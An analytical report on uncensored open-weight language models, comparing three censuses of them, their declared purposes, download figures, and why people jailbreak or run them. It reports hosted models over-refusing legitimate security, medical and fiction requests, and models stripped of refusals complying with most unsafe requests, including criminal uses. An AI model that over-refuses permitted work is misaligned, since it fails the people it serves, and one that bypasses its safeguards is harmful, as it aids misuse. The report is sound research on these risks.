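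### Three counts that seem to disagree

Most uncensored models are on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 11,598 of them there by July 2025. The number of new ones rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, a census 10a Labs published in September 2026, found only 3,471 originals from January 2024 to March 2026. The second count is about two thirds lower, but the number of models probably didn't fall, since more people were making them.

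Most of the difference comes from copies. When someone publishes an uncensored model, other people compress it to fit on an ordinary computer and publish the smaller versions separately. 10a Labs counted 3,471 originals and 8,164 of these copies, or about 2.4 per original. The ratio varies widely, and one maker's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies by other people. Lin and colleagues included copies in their total, where they made up 8,647 of the 11,598 models. Without copies, their earlier census has 2,951 models. The later 10a Labs census has 4,018, counting its 3,471 originals and 547 models that people made by merging others.

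The two studies also define "uncensored" differently. 10a Labs counted a model only if someone had deliberately removed its safeguards. Lin and colleagues counted any model without proper safeguards, even if it never had any. The most downloaded model they counted as "uncensored" is Mistral-7B, an ordinary model that the company Mistral released without moderation.

Neither team could test every model. Lin and colleagues trained a program to identify uncensored models from their descriptions and the models and datasets they were based on. They then tested 84 of the models it had labelled uncensored, which answered 69% of harmful prompts, compared with 23% for 22 ordinary models. 10a Labs used GPT-5 to sort 17,727 search results and did not check its accuracy against human judgements.

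A third count, in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), is 8,608 repositories (pages that usually hold one model each). Sokhansanj searched for "roleplay" as well as words such as "uncensored", so his total may include models that refuse requests as often as any other.

The earliest dates in these counts are unreliable. Lin and colleagues report that the first 36 uncensored models all appeared on 2 March 2022. According to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Hugging Face gave a single date to every model older than its records, which probably explains the shared date. This doesn't affect the rise after April 2023. But if smaller versions of existing models were as common in March 2025 as in the whole census, only about 220 of that month's 872 models were new.

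### What the models and applications are for

Makers usually describe what their models are good for. Lin and colleagues searched these descriptions for 61 tags, which they grouped into ten purposes. A model can have more than one purpose.

| Declared purpose | Models | Share of 11,598 |
|---|---|---|
| General uncensored content | 5,056 | 44% |
| Sexual or otherwise adult role-play | 3,446 | 30% |
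| Sexual content | 2,411 | 21% |
| Adult storytelling | 2,369 | 20% |
| Violent content | 832 | 7% |
| Unrestricted coding | 807 | 7% |
| Offensive cybersecurity | 413 | 4% |
| Medical advice and anatomy | 390 | 3% |
| Hateful or insulting speech | 238 | 2% |
| Self-harm and mental health | 237 | 2% |

Fiction and sex are clearly much more common purposes than programming. The motives behind the largest group, "general uncensored content", are mostly unclear, because such content could appeal to a novelist, a security tester or a fraudster.

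10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model. Of these, 37% were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and 16% processed documents. The rest included coding tools and programs for adult role-play and storytelling.

The lab classed 411 of the applications (25%) as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, because they could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. "Malicious" covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also content "that specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could include a great deal of fiction. The census lists 257 cybersecurity tools, 9 malware generators and 92 programs for adult role-play or stories. Even if all 358 of these were malicious, at least 53 of the 411 would have to be other kinds of application.

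Lin and colleagues got a much lower figure, classing 14 of the 229 GitHub applications they found, or 6%, as malicious and most of the others as benign. All 14 were for adult role-play or stories, including one that imitates Hitler. Two people read the applications' documentation and code, whereas 10a Labs relied on a single pass by GPT-5, so its 25% is a rough estimate. Neither figure measures the share of applications that help people commit crimes.

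Some developers may use an uncensored model without having looked for one. One family of uncensored models powers 30% of the applications in the later census, which 10a Labs attributes mainly to a popular registry that lets developers install the family with one command. A developer who wants a free model for summarising documents might choose one of these models for convenience.

### Why downloads are not users

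Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies about 179 million in total. The ten most downloaded models account for almost half of these, and most of the ten are ordinary models, such as Mistral-7B, that needed no alteration. Only 8% of the models in the census had more than 10,000 downloads.

Hugging Face's public figures also don't show how many people downloaded a model. Sokhansanj points out that someone who rents a new server for each run may download the model again each time. An automated test that fetches a fresh copy every night would add 365 downloads a year without adding a user. The figures can also understate use, because one downloaded copy can serve thousands of people through a website and Hugging Face hides the count for some models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses the company's internal records, which exclude duplicate downloads,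 and describes the public figures as less precise.

The number of uploads is a poor measure of demand too. Three accounts made 52% of the copies that 10a Labs counted. One of them belongs to a student who has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, only about 6% of them uncensored. The applications on GitHub have about 11,600 stars (users' bookmarks) in total, an average of seven each, so many may have few users besides the person who wrote them.

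### Curiosity, fun and worry

A jailbreak takes less commitment than a new model, since the user only has to type a different prompt. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attack language models, starting with those most active in online discussions. The interviewees included professors, software engineers, an artist and someone who managed inventory at a cannabis farm.

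Most of the people interviewed attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" said one. Some were also worried about what the models might do. One participant wanted people to see that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did not have the technology under control, which was the closest anyone interviewed came to protest. Others attacked models for a living, hoped to be hired to do it, or enjoyed the attention, including one whose joke about ChatGPT had reached 100,000 people.

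Inie and colleagues define the activity as non-malicious, but they recruited people who shared their attacks openly and acknowledge that a criminal would be unlikely to confess to them. "Censorship" and "unwanted safety" are among the researchers' early labels for what participants talked about, but neither became a main motive in their analysis. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Participants had hardly had time to conclude that ChatGPT was getting worse, so the interviews can't show whether that belief later led people to jailbreaks.

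Later work adds a few motives. The researchers interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) attacked models to fill gaps in existing tests, meet their organisations' needs and make models safer. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) argues that people can use jailbreaks to expose automated accounts that spread propaganda on social media. Its main example is a widely shared but unverified screenshot.

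In mid-2024, Grosse and Ebert surveyed a much broader group for *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), questioning 906 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least once a week. About 350 remembered a refusal, and 231, roughly two thirds of them, said they had tried to make the chatbot give an answer it had refused. This is compatible with Kireyev's logs, in which few refusals led directly to a jailbreak attempt, because a single attempt in a year of use counts in the survey. Grosse and Ebert also counted any attempt to overcome a refusal, which could be as simple as asking again.

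The survey offered three reasons for these attempts, which were about equally popular: exploring the chatbot's limits (129 people), entertainment (121) and getting specific information (120). It did not list protest or the belief that the company had weakened the model as reasons. Participants could add their own reasons, but only two did. One was writing a book with a gory scene, and the other thought the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request.

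### Why people run uncensored models

The motive most relevant to developers is avoiding false positives. Lin and colleagues found 1,390 models made for coding, security or medicine, and think people created them because ordinary models often refuse questions in these fields. Some security companies publish their own. In NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, from May 2026, the head of an AI security company says that models without safeguards can help with cybersecurity research and with catching criminals. A developer whose work on a login system keeps triggering a hosted model's cybersecurity filter has an obvious reason to try one. But none of the three censuses measured how many makers or users had run into false positives.

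Fiction writers have a similar complaint. *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024) asked comedians to try writing with language models. Several were frustrated that the models avoided sexual material, dark humour and offensive jokes, and one thought performers should be able to set the filters themselves. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of AI chat assistant users, censorship was one of the two most common frustrations. It came up in 26 open-ended answers (15.3%), mostly about ChatGPT and Claude. Neither study shows that these people went on to use an uncensored model.

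*Open AI in the Wild* reports that members of r/LocalLLaMA, the forum for people who run models at home, used uncensored models for horror stories and erotic role-play, and that they defended the role-play as a safer alternative to conventional pornography. Refusals of explicit role-play are usually deliberate provider policy rather than false positives, and these users disagree with the policy.

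Chinese models also censor political topics. *R1dacted* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 refuses some politically sensitive questions even when people run it on their own computers. R1 1776, one of the most popular models in Lin and colleagues' census, is a version of DeepSeek-R1 that the American company Perplexity altered to answer such questions. Someone who chooses it for that reason may not object to refusals about weapons or malware.

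Chinese models' share of new uncensored repositories rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025. 10a Labs thinks the makers of these repositories mainly wanted to work with Alibaba's Qwen models because so many people already used them. The rise doesn't mean that makers had become more concerned about Chinese censorship.

People also run models at home for privacy. One forum member worked in therapy and needed to keep patients' information on their own computer. An ordinary open-weight model would meet that need just as well, unless it refused to discuss what the patients said.

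Some people want uncensored models as a matter of principle. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing refusals, told NPR that a very small number of companies decide what is acceptable, which creates "a stifling intellectual climate". Some r/LocalLLaMA members similarly saw talk of safety as a way for large companies to get regulations that would keep out competitors. According to Wu, the #Keep4o protesters' demands included the release of model weights. That would let people keep a model they liked, but it need not involve removing the model's refusals.

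Makers of uncensored models can also have a commercial motive. The company Venice.ai commissioned one and sells access to it alongside mainstream models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Other people then published 73 repackaged versions of the uncensored model on Hugging Face.

Finally, some people want help with crimes. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings about uncensored models on three forums used by criminals. Most advertised applications, and the others gave advice on building one. NPR describes a user of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched a bomb attack with an "uncensored" AI. Criminals have a reason to hide their purpose, so every source on motives probably understates how common this one is.

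### How many people say "lobotomised"

None of the three censuses counted how often makers describe the original model as "lobotomised" or "nerfed". The study of r/LocalLLaMA doesn't count these words either, and there seems to be no other published figure. A search of the public descriptions on Hugging Face could easily produce one, but it would show how makers advertise their models, not necessarily why people download them.

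The closest statement to "lobotomised" in the r/LocalLLaMA study is that a model limited for safety is like "a dull knife that can't cut". Both descriptions treat refusal as a loss of ability, but careful safety training usually reduces a model's ability only a little. Uncensoring a model can make it answer requests it used to refuse, but can't make it more capable than it was.

Uncensored models make more sense as a response to refusals than to a suspected decline in a hosted model's programming ability. About 41% of the repositories in 10a Labs' census are for models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which run on a good laptop and are far weaker than the leading hosted models. A developer annoyed by bad code from Claude Code would get worse code from one of these, though a developer annoyed by refusals might reasonably accept that.

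### Do disputed restrictions lead to more uncensored models?

If beliefs about restrictions drive people to uncensored models, uploads or downloads of those models should rise after a widely disputed restriction. None of the three censuses tested this, and there seems to be no such study of web searches either. 10a Labs' census covers some of the relevant period, but its dates make it hard to use.

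| Disputed change | Date | Problem for a test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 replaces earlier models | August 2025 | New applications had already begun to increase faster by mid-2025 |
| ChatGPT reroutes sensitive messages | September 2025 | The same increase was under way, and a new tool came out soon afterwards |
| Codex sends flagged requests to a weaker model | February 2026 | The new tool accounted for over half of new originals |
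| Claude Code gets worse | March and April 2026 | The data end in early March |
| Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard | June 2026 | The data had ended |

Weidmann's new tool automated work that used to need an expert. Makers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before its release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. In the first quarter of 2026, 54% of new originals came from the tool. Subtracting that share from the 338 leaves about 155 a month, still well above 89. Something else was probably increasing production too, but these figures don't show that it was anger about restrictions.

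Better open-weight models are the most likely cause of the rise that Lin and colleagues measured. Every new model gives makers something to alter, and each improvement makes the altered versions more useful. The rise began shortly after Meta's first Llama model made it popular to run language models at home, and Llama 2 and Mistral-7B followed later in 2023. One maker in the later census altered models from 72 families in 79 days. Someone working at that speed is unlikely to be reacting to a particular decision by OpenAI or Anthropic.

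New applications on GitHub followed a different pattern, rising from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise sped up before Weidmann's tool appeared, and 10a Labs links it to the registry that made installation easy. The evidence for that link, too, is only that the dates coincide, which is the same kind of evidence one would have for the effect of a disputed restriction.

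A proper test would compare uncensored models with other adaptations of the same open-weight models. Suppose makers publish 80 original uncensored models in the month before a restriction and 100 in the month after. If ordinary adaptations rise from 400 to 500 over the same period, both have grown by 25%, and the restriction probably had no effect. If ordinary adaptations stay at 400, the restriction is a plausible cause. Researchers would need to repeat this for several restrictions, because a single rise could have many explanations.

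The data for such a test exist. Anyone can see when a model appeared on Hugging Face, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* used the company's internal records, which include weekly downloads since June 2020. The public site shows only downloads for the last month and the all-time total, so outsiders cannot reconstruct the weeks around a past dispute unless somebody recorded the figures at the time.

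### Misuse that no provider can monitor

Providers of hosted models can combine trained refusals, classifiers and account checks, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls defence in depth. People who run an uncensored model on their own computer avoid all of these safeguards, and nobody else sees what they ask.

Sokhansanj found that 20 models altered to remove refusals complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests, such as requests for help with crime or election disinformation, compared with 19.2% for unaltered models. The test did not measure whether the answers would work, and a small model may comply with a request for dangerous instructions but get them wrong. However, Bengio and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. A safeguard that a provider adds to a hosted model today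 may therefore protect against a given kind of misuse for only a limited time.

Withdrawing a dangerous model is also very hard. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models in their census were also on other websites. After 10a Labs collected its data, an account that had published 936 repackaged models disappeared from Hugging Face, but people who had already downloaded the models could keep using and sharing them.

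The resulting harm is difficult to estimate. NPR acknowledges that its examples are anecdotes, and some are only claims by anonymous users. The best-documented harm involves images rather than text. According to Bengio and colleagues, altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Language models have contributed to related abuse. Lin and colleagues describe a commercial role-play service, built partly on uncensored models, that hosted prompts involving children.

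That service ran on a company's servers, so somebody could in principle have monitored it. Few such services were available through the usual channels in 2025. Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among 529 on OpenRouter, a large service that gives developers access to many companies' models.

### The defence of uncensored models

Defenders reply that most people use these models lawfully, and that providers drive some of them away by refusing too much. The first claim is plausible. Most declared purposes are legal for adults in many countries, and even 10a Labs classed three quarters of the applications as ambiguous. But the number of applications doesn't show how often each is used. And even if 999 people in 1,000 write stories and one plans an attack, the harm depends on how much the model helps that one person.

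Some r/LocalLLaMA members argue that there will always be bad actors, whichever models are available. This is true of determined, skilled people who could alter a model themselves, but it is less convincing for those who would not have known how to begin, since NPR reports that altering a model now takes a cheap laptop and sometimes only a few minutes.

Weidmann also told NPR that if governments and large companies have unrestricted models and nobody else does, "power structures" will become permanent. Jeremy Howard objected to Anthropic's limit on AI development work on similar grounds. The argument is stronger for abilities that help people compete or criticise the powerful than for help with weapons, which most people don't want their neighbours to have either.

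The claim about excessive refusal is right about only some of these users. Fewer mistaken refusals would help security testers, doctors and people whose harmless questions are misread by a chatbot. They would make little difference to people who want erotic role-play, because the provider refuses that deliberately and would have to change its policy to allow it. People who attack models for fun might be disappointed if there were no restrictions left to bypass.

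Providers can therefore keep some developers by making their filters more accurate, or by giving verified security workers more access, as OpenAI does. Even a perfect filter would refuse someone who wanted to use AI for scam calls, as one person on a cybercrime forum did, according to NPR. Another user there recommended Weidmann's tool.
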